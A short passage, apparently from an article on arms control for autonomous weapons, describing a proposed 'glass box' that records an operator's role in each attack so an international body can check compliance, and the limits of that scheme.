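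Other states would need a way to check compliance. Outsiders can't see whether a person chose the target, and the owner can change the software after an inspection. Amoroso and colleagues favour a "glass box", an idea from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on such weapons. Each weapon would automatically record and securely store the operator's part in every attack, and an international body could ask for the record if it had good reason to suspect a violation. If the record included the raw sensor data, it could also help show whether someone had deceived the weapon. A loitering munition would have to transmit its record before it exploded, and jamming could prevent that.
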